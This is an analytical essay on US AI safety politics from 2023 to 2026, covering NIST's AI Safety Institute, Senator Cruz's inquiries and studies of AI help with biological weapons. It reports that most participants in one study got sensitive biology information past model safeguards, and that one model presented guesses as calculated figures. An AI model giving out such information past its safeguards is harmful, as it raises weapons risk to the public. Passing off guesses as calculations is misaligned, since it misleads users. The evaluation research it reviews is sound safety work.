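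Peer review would probably have improved the MIT classroom exercise, since any competent referee would have asked for a control group. RAND's study already had one. A referee might have said that twelve teams were too few, but the study was much closer than the MIT papers to what the committee was asking for, which made it an odd example to pick. The lawmakers may have chosen it because they knew RAND was in line for money, or only because it was recent and came from a famous institution.

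The charge that the field was self-referential is better supported, given what 1a3orn found that autumn by tracing one policy paper's citations. The complaint about secrecy also had some basis, since Anthropic had not released the data behind its warnings. One argument for a government institute is that it could check evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) also cited the letter as support for the view that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's effects on society, had other priorities and wanted NIST to build methods that were empirically sound and also protected people's rights.

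### More money for the institute

In January 2024 Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to set up the institute, as Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). On 22 February Stevens and Obernolte led a matching request in the House, which Stevens's office announced in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lofgren, Ted Lieu, James Baird and Tom Kean also signed it.

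The House members wanted the money to pay for experts in red-teaming, a consortium of outside organisations, and a Joint Research Center that would develop ways to evaluate AI systems. The senators also listed "joint research partnerships". Three of the people who had criticised NIST's plans for outside research in December were now asking for money that would partly support research with outsiders. This was consistent with their earlier criticism, because they had objected to the lack of a competition and to weak methods, and developing better methods requires funding.

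Young, Heinrich and Rounds had each hosted a Horizon fellow in their offices, as a critic of the network could point out. The Senate and House letters also share a sentence about "fostering an environment of collaboration", so the two groups evidently worked from a common draft. That is normal for companion letters and is weak evidence of who wrote them. Horizon's fellows may have favoured the request, but they are unlikely to have persuaded Lofgren, Stevens and Obernolte, who had just signed a sharp criticism of AI safety research.

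Schumer announced in March that the institute would get up to $10 million. But Congress cut NIST's overall funding by 10 per cent in the same budget year, a cut Lofgren (2024) complained about in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities*. By late May NIST was spending $6 million on the institute.

It is unclear whether NIST made the two awards. In written answers to the committee later that year, NIST (2024) explained what it wanted the institute's money for but did not mention RAND or any grant of this kind. Budget cuts could have prevented the awards even without the lawmakers' letter. NIST had to cut $33 million from its research account, including a planned $12.3 million from grants and similar awards, mostly ones it had not yet made. It also said it had tried to protect priority areas such as emerging technologies, so a modest AI grant might have survived.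 This evidence does not show that the letter caused RAND to lose a grant.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On the day Schumer announced the money, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had run OpenAI's work on language model alignment, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots using people's ratings of their answers. He had also put the chance of "doom" at about 50 per cent once AI reaches human level, though many accounts of his view left out that condition.

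According to VentureBeat's sources, staff feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The sources also said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him herself and that the department had rushed the hiring through without telling people. The committee had made a similar complaint in December, when NIST also seemed to have settled on its choice before telling anyone.

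The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Its story could be true even if only two employees were unhappy. The following week, The Daily Beast called it a "mutiny". In April, Ars Technica referred more cautiously to "rumors" of opposition, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica found no public sign that anyone had resigned, according to a copy of its article on NewsBlur. The Commerce Department neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying it did not comment on staffing.

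Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work the order required on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. That seems generous, because Christiano's expertise was in training and testing AI systems, not biology or weapons. But Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists were nervous about testing general-purpose models for "hypothetical risks". He said it would be a shame if the appointment drove good scientists out, and that Raimondo should reconsider if it did.

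Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety in mid-April. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* also named four other leaders, including Mark Latonero, who came from the White House, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford.

Christiano's critics concentrated on his forecast, which was a poor reason to reject him, because someone who expects disaster can still run a fair test. They could have put more emphasis on his role at Anthropic. Like Matheny, he had been one of the first five members of the trust that oversees the company, and he was moving to an institute that would test its models. He gave up his seat on the trust to take the job, which resolved the formal conflict of interest.

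### The hearing of May 2024

Before Locascio testified to the committee on 22 May, civil-society groups had already addressed which dangers the institute should study. In March the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Mozilla and others wrote to Raimondo, arguing that dealing with theoretical risks begins with the harm AI is already doing, as Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains.

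Foushee, who had earlier dismissed existential risks as science fiction, pressed the same point at the hearing. She told Locascio that she was worried about "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute. According to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024), she asked whether it would neglect "concrete tangible harms confronting us right now". Locascio replied that the institute would focus on "safety science", test language models, and make sure that everything it did was "science based".

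This did not answer the question. A small institute can study both racial bias and biological weapons scientifically, but it still has to decide how much to spend on each. NIST gave a better answer in writing when Lucas asked why the institute needed $50 million. It planned to test the most advanced models before release and to develop methods covering cyber operations, synthetic content, harm to individuals and communities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The plan therefore included present harms, but NIST did not say how it would divide the money among these risks. Of the $50 million, $40.1 million was for the institute and the rest was for AI work in NIST's laboratories.

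Foushee did not pursue the matter in her own written questions, which were about a forensic science center that had lost its NIST funding. Other members were more worried about whether NIST could afford the institute. Suzanne Bonamici and Gabe Amo, both Democrats, asked what it would have to give up if money stayed short, and Locascio said it would be "very, very tough" to continue its work without more money. *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024) reports that Lucas praised NIST's work on AI but feared that its new duties would distract it from its core programmes. He also asked in writing why the institute had taken until 21 May to publish a statement of its aims. NIST said the institute's director had started only in February and had needed time to hire staff and consult people.

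The committee still tried to give the institute a firmer legal basis. By October 2024 it had approved H.R. 9497, a bipartisan bill to authorise the institute's work. ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, urged congressional leaders to pass such legislation before the session ended (ITI and ARI, 2024).

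## Senator Cruz's inquiries and the conservative campaign of 2024

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further than the House Science Committee and opposed the executive order itself. In 2024 he used the complaints about Open Philanthropy's money to attack the order. Between July and November he wrote to four federal agencies, RAND and the Justice Department.

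The scholars who had first criticised the network, such as Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, wanted Congress to deal with the harm AI was already doing. Cruz adopted their argument that the network's rules would protect big companies, but he treated their concern about algorithmic discrimination as a pretext for censorship.

### The reporting Cruz relied on

All four of Cruz's letters to agencies cited Politico's 2023 investigation of Horizon fellows and its January 2024 article about the campaign against Biden's AI order. That article, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), reported that Cruz's aides were exploring changes to the Defense Production Act as a way to "hobble" the order. Republican committee staff were also reportedly slowing down all AI regulation that came before them. Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group that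 the Koch brothers founded, had sued the Commerce Department for its records on the subject, and the trade association NetChoice predicted a "swift rebuke from the courts".

These opponents objected mainly on legal grounds. The act dates from the Korean War, and they thought Biden was using a law about producing goods to regulate software. Benjamin Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, answered that there was, "no kidding", a national security concern. Senator Mike Rounds, who had said that AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night, told Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI. A lawmaker could evidently accept much of the network's warning about biology and still reject the order. The legal objection also had nothing to do with who paid whose salary, and the Politico article does not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism.

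Cruz cited the article for his claim that the order would chill innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". It is a poor source for the second half, because it describes the technology lobby as fighting the order.

In February, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each had spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. Registering lobbyists was a real but small change for a movement that had worked in Washington mostly through think tanks and fellowships. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that the watchdog OpenSecrets had counted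 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* later described a loosely coordinated campaign on the other side, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Charles Koch.

On 8 March the New York Post said in a headline that the effective altruism movement was "secretly placing followers" in Biden's White House. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, which weakens the claim of secrecy, as it does Fortune's earlier use of "covertly". Cruz nevertheless took one of his main claims from the Post story.

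### How conservative writers changed the criticism

Some conservative outlets at first simply repeated what AI-ethics scholars had told Politico. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* passed on Raji's argument that licensing would entrench the leading companies, along with Open Philanthropy's denial that it chose or placed the fellows.

By April 2024 the argument had changed. The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* blamed effective altruists for bringing together "a coalition of leftist issues groups" that wanted to censor AI. In fact, the people most concerned about racial bias in AI had been among effective altruism's sharpest critics the previous autumn.

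As evidence of censorship, the article cited Google's Gemini model, which it accused of having a "far-left, anti-white ideology". It noted that a Google paper on Gemini referred to the executive order, but that reference does not show that the order, let alone Open Philanthropy, shaped the model. The article also alleged "direct pay for play", because Moskovitz had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to help elect him. *New story about Dustin Moskovitz*, an Effective Altruism Forum post quoting a profile, apparently describes the same meeting and adds that the two men had never met before. The money may well have bought Moskovitz the meeting, but The Federalist named no policy that he got in return.

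The Federalist had a stronger case against a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, which would have created an agency able to seize a model's weights and order a general moratorium on frontier AI. A reader could object to such drastic powers without accepting a theory about censorship. The Federalist conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass.

### The letters of 1 July 2024

Cruz sent nearly identical letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Transportation. The White House had announced in April that agencies had finished everything the order required in its first 180 days and had hired 150 people into AI roles. In his letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz asked who had done all the work and suggested that the answer "may be" people on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel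 Act (IPA), whose outside employers can keep paying them.

This was a guess. Earlier in the letter, Cruz himself wrote that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees extra duties, and he gave no reason for thinking they had not. Much of what the order required in its first six months was reports, plans and guidance, which career officials routinely write.

The guess fits some of the four agencies worse than others. In a footnote to the FTC letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz acknowledged that the order encouraged independent agencies to act but set no deadlines for them. The FTC therefore had no deadlines to meet, but Cruz still asked in the body of the letter who had met them.

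The NSF relied on the IPA openly. In his letter to the agency (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz noted that it had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions, more than ten times the number of AI hires he found suspiciously low. Most of these people presumably had nothing to do with AI. The request also implies that taxpayers bore at least part of the cost, whereas Cruz described the programme as a way to get talent "at no cost". He complained, fairly, that the budget request did not identify the organisations the people came from.

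Cruz's strongest complaint was about records. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had told lawmakers in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacked complete and accurate data on the IPA and did not know how often agencies used it. Cruz was also right that a committee deciding whether to pay for new AI staff should know how many an agency already has. Commerce had asked for 39 more positions across three offices, and Transportation for nine, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's (2024) letter to Transportation.

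The letters were much weaker on donors. Citing the New York Post, Cruz wrote that Moskovitz "is paying the salaries of his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. In fact, Horizon paid the fellows, and Moskovitz was only one of its donors. Of these three bodies, Cruz wrote only to Commerce, probably because his committee does not oversee the other two.

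Cruz's other example was Eric Schmidt, who had stopped running Google years earlier. From the examples of Schmidt and Moskovitz, Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration "from the inside". Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, but the letters don't show that either man was acting for a large AI company. Cruz did not mention the AI fellows in the Senate whom Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped to fund, or the Horizon fellow whom his committee had hired.

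In a footnote, Cruz also named two officials who had previously worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano of the AI Safety Institute had worked at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Agencies that hire people who understand the technology usually hire them from the companies that build it.

Cruz asked each agency to list everyone working for it under the IPA or similar programmes, with their titles, offices and duties, and to supply the written agreements. He also asked how many people it had hired for AI work since October 2023 and how many existing employees had taken on such work. The answers to that question would have tested his guess. He did not ask who ultimately paid the borrowed staff. An IPA agreement might show that Horizon was paying a salary, but not where Horizon got the money, which was the point of the accusation.

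The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, omitted several of the letters' qualifications. It claimed that agencies had completed "all required actions" by April, though NIST still had until late July to write its red-teaming guidelines. It also referred to "Big-Tech funded AI fellows" as if Cruz had already found them.

### RAND and the charge of censorship

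Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny at RAND on 13 September, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter he repeatedly mentions Vice President Harris, calling her the "AI Czar". He opens by accusing the administration of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" on social media, a phrase he took from a Supreme Court dissent. The majority had ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had censored anyone.

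Cruz then argued that AI regulation was the next stage of the same campaign, and that RAND had worked on both. His letter, from the Senate Commerce Committee, makes many specific claims, most of which can be checked. He wrote, for example, that Matheny had "openly admitted" helping to draft the order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a later article hostile to RAND, reports that Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting, where he told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" a "key executive action" due the following week.

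| Cruz's claim | His source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly of section 4 | Politico | Press report; RAND admitted only to initial recommendations |
| Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order | Politico | Overstated; he was speaking at an internal meeting |
| The order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations | The testimony and the order | Wrong about the measures, mostly right about the subjects |
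| Matheny is an Anthropic trustee | Anthropic's 2023 announcement | Nine months out of date |
| Matheny sits on Horizon's board | Horizon's website | Broadly right; the Washington Examiner calls it an advisory board |
| Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | Bordelon, February 2024 | Wrong; Bordelon wrote of "close ties to the AI industry" |
| Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk | Politico and grant pages | Documented, but leaves out the biosecurity gift |
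| Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation in 2021 and 2022 | Federal spending records | Documented |

Cruz also cited Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, as a link between RAND and OpenAI, though her history with OpenAI makes her an odd choice as evidence that RAND was serving its interests. She had left OpenAI's board ten months earlier, after voting with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman. One of the articles in Cruz's footnote reports a warning by her and another former director that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

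The censorship charge had some basis. RAND had studied misinformation for the government, and Cruz quoted one of its reports as suggesting that officials might "track the spread of false and misleading information" in virtual worlds. In an April 2024 paper, two RAND researchers suggested that the government could set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms. Someone who thinks the government should not set such requirements could reasonably object to that paper. The administration had also encouraged the link between AI safety and the regulation of speech. At the 2023 summit on AI safety, Harris had included disinformation among AI's threats, and NIST later gave developers guidance on "mis- and disinformation or hate speech".

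Cruz claimed that the "individuals and organizations" behind the AI rules were "the very same ones" that had helped with censorship, but he named nobody who had done both. He also did not connect RAND's misinformation research to its work on the order. RAND is a large institution where different people study different things.

He also misdescribed the order, writing that section 4 set out a "plan to control speech" and that companies would have to show how well they met NIST's "woke" safety standards. Section 4 required companies to report on a small class of very powerful models, which the order defined by dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The part of section 4 closest to speech, on synthetic content, called for work on labelling AI-generated material and on preventing models from producing child sexual abuse material.

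Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in the order, name everyone who had worked on it, and list its federal grants on misinformation and AI. He also asked which RAND staff had been paid by another organisation for their work at RAND. This was a more useful question about outside influence than any he had put to the agencies. He set a deadline of 27 September.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

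Republicans won the Senate in November, which put Cruz in line to chair the Commerce Committee. On 21 November he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). 1a3orn had criticised the Centre's paper on open-weight models a year earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published Cruz's letter in early December.

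That law requires people to register if they carry out political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation. Cruz documented the Centre's political activities well. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and, according to its own annual report, met policymakers in Washington. It was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz expected the Centre to claim the law's exemption for academic work, and pointed out that the Justice Department had recently advised that any political activity rules out the exemption.

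Cruz was much vaguer about the foreign principal. The Centre collaborated with the British institute on research, but he produced no evidence of a payment, request or instruction from the British government. He wrote that the Centre was a "principal of a foreign agent", which is not quite a term in the law. He may have meant that the Centre was the foreign principal and its lobbying staff were the agents. That would be a more plausible reading of the statute, but then the staff would have had to register, and he named none who had lobbied.

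Cruz's letter does not mention Open Philanthropy, one of the Centre's funders. The omission helped his case, because naming a large American donor would have made the Centre look less like an instrument of a foreign state. He described the Centre as focused on "left-wing social policy", citing its website's mentions of unemployment and inequality. He also called the British institute a "regulator", though it tests models and has no regulatory powers.

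Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024), a Reuters report, treated the letter as a complaint about European governments, and the committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, encouraged this reading. The release claimed only that the Centre did "not appear" to have registered, while the letter said outright that it had not, then asked the Justice Department for any record of when it did.

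The Centre told FedScoop, in *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment. All four agencies in the earlier inquiries had failed to answer the committee's staff before the July letters. Cruz's letter to Garland, sent months after the deadlines for the agencies and RAND had passed, cites nothing that any of them had sent him since July. By then he had announced no finding that a donor had changed a federal policy.

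### The missing argument about biological weapons

Cruz did not mention biological weapons in any of his six letters. The omission is most striking in his letter to RAND, where he complained of "undefined" and "amorphous" harms, even though the first danger in the order's definition of a dual-use model was that it would help non-experts make biological and other weapons. His total of gifts to RAND left out only the one for biosecurity. In his letter to Garland, he cited an international scientific report as evidence that people worried about AI safety meant disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, but the report also discusses biological weapons.

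Cruz could have argued from the evidence. By July 2024 RAND and OpenAI had both published controlled studies that found little or no benefit from language models, and Alstott had given the Senate a much more alarming account. Cruz cited Alstott's testimony but not RAND's study. He may not have objected to the biological provisions, or he may have thought censorship was a better election-year issue.

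The Republican platform of July 2024 also made no exception for those provisions, promising to repeal the whole order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nextgov/FCW, in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, that Biden had brought this on himself by acting without Congress, which had "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for legislation. His claim is too strong, since the House Science Committee approved a bipartisan bill for the AI Safety Institute later that year, but the order had given Republicans something to campaign against.

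The question about evidence came from a Democrat, Ted Lieu. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems. A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he told Politico that being scared was not enough to legislate on. He wanted to know which specific danger a law would prevent before writing it.

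## What later tests found about AI and biological weapons

Lieu's question had no good answer in 2024. Since then, models have become much better at answering questions about biology, and AI companies have said they can no longer rule out that their products would help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers have also run one large trial in a real laboratory, whose results are easy to misread.

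### The review of December 2024

The sceptics' case was probably strongest at the end of 2024. That December, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that current language models and specialised biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. They compared the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test of Claude 3 for which Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" with little detail. They added that no study had shown whether better information led to success at the later, practical steps of an attack.

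The review also cited the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had agreed with the sceptics in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk. Senator Todd Young, a member of the commission, had a Horizon fellow from the network helping him with its work.

Peppin and colleagues called the existing studies immature, often speculative and sometimes opaque. Studies that weak cannot establish either that models are safe or that they are dangerous, so "no immediate risk" was a reasonable judgement about the models of the day but not a basis for judging later ones. Some of the authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which build language models and have an interest in light regulation.

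The review's account of what models know was soon out of date. In spring 2025, SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks the kind of troubleshooting questions that people normally learn to answer through practice. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). This result does not fit Deborah Raji's objection that such material was easy to find online, because the experts could use the internet.

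### The companies' own ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include automatic filters on requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help these protections were meant to prevent.

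Part of the evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with only the internet, according to *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news outlet Último Segundo. In a 2024 experiment with basic biology procedures, Anthropic had found no evidence that Claude helped. Both the model and the task had changed by 2025, so the two results do not conflict. Company trials of this kind were also tiny, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier ones for using samples of eight to ten people.

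OpenAI followed in July 2025, rating ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology. OpenAI uses that rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was giving the rating as a precaution. Transformer reported that in December OpenAI described a later model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

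It is prudent for a company to add safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger. But citing the rating as proof of the danger repeats the mistake of 2023, when policy papers cited demonstrations as if they were measurements.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, used two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found this "difficult to say with full confidence". It judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

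One exercise relevant to CB-2 paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but every pair had the model, so the exercise didn't measure the time saved.

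Anthropic gave the same two ratings to Claude Opus 5 in July and to Mythos 5.1 in September, when it said it was assuming CB-1 "conservatively". It had repeated the crop exercise with five pairs, and this time the specialists did slightly better. With so few teams, either result could be luck. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Testers also found that it sometimes presented guesses as calculated figures and that only people who knew the subject noticed, which is a reason to expect novices to benefit less than experts.

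Anthropic and OpenAI set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. A high rating obliges them to pay for safeguards and refuse some customers, but it also advertises a powerful product, so they have incentives both to avoid one and to give one. Outside checks are limited. In a review posted on LessWrong, MCNAIR pointed out that the September rating relied heavily on tests with human participants. It worked from what Anthropic had published, so it could check the company's reasoning but not its results.

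### The laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI models could beat virologists on a written test, but it was unclear whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, a co-author of the largest trial on this question gave this uncertainty as the reason for running it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on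 five tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
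|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Nine successes are too few to compare two groups. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with success so rare, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

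The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). That range includes both no effect and a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. The trial therefore neither shows that AI gave these novices useful help nor rules it out, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely, at least from the models of mid-2025. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned.

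Some of the smaller results favoured AI. Among people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without it. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without the statistical correction that OpenAI had applied in 2024, so one significant result is not strong evidence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with AI thought less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

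In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, offered an explanation for the poor results. They went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their final attempt with a workable plan. So up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded (12 of 29), compared with 21 per cent on the original count (12 of 56).

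The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a new trial to find more benefit, but it can't replace a trial, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and correct advice helps only those who ask for it and follow it.

SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, also challenged the idea that the need for practical skill protects the public. It argued in October 2026 that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells without AI, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. If basic skills are easier to learn than experts thought, the danger is greater with or without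 a chatbot, and that favours synthesis screening over limits on models.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even someone who finished every task would have been a long way from making a weapon. The models it used were several generations old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones.

### The same generation of models on a computer

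Zhang and colleagues published their study in the same month as the laboratory trial and used many of the same models, but their participants worked only on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, and novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

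The study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience testing language models. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them is rough. However, the gain over the internet is too large to be due to chance, and it is the clearest evidence so far that AI can help untrained people with this sort of work. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some novices were evidently ignoring good answers or making them worse.

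*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an academic review from September 2026, calls the evidence mixed and concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with on-screen analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, the trials have focused too much on novices, especially since most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors.

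### Who paid for the newer evidence

The complaint that a small circle of funders shaped the evidence in 2023 applies to this research too. The laboratory trial received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and from the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main measure in advance and assessing samples blind also left little room to bias the result.

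SecureBio, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, created the virology test and helped to develop tests that Anthropic uses. SecureBio and RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, wrote the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Several of the computer study's authors came from SecureBio, and the study's other main participant, Scale AI, sells services to AI developers. Zhang has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Deloitte, which tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic, had bought Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked on the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies.

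Almost all of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. That does not make the findings wrong, and not all of them suit the funders. Government money may not make the research more independent soon. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million from the state and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Facts, practical help and attacks

People on both sides of this argument often confuse three claims: that models can supply the relevant facts, that they help novices in practice, and that they make an attack more likely. The evidence for the first claim is now strong. Models outscore most experts on difficult written tests, although they still present some wrong answers as certain.

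Later tests partly support the claim about practical help. In 2025, AI clearly helped novices with computer-based tasks, but its effect in the laboratory was probably modest and possibly nil. The evidence on 2026 models is only indirect, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them.

There is very little evidence that AI has made an attack more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. That judgement assumes a benefit nearly double the top of the range in the actual trial, where forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the present risk and is more concerned about models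 built for biology, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's summary of a New York Times analysis (2026).

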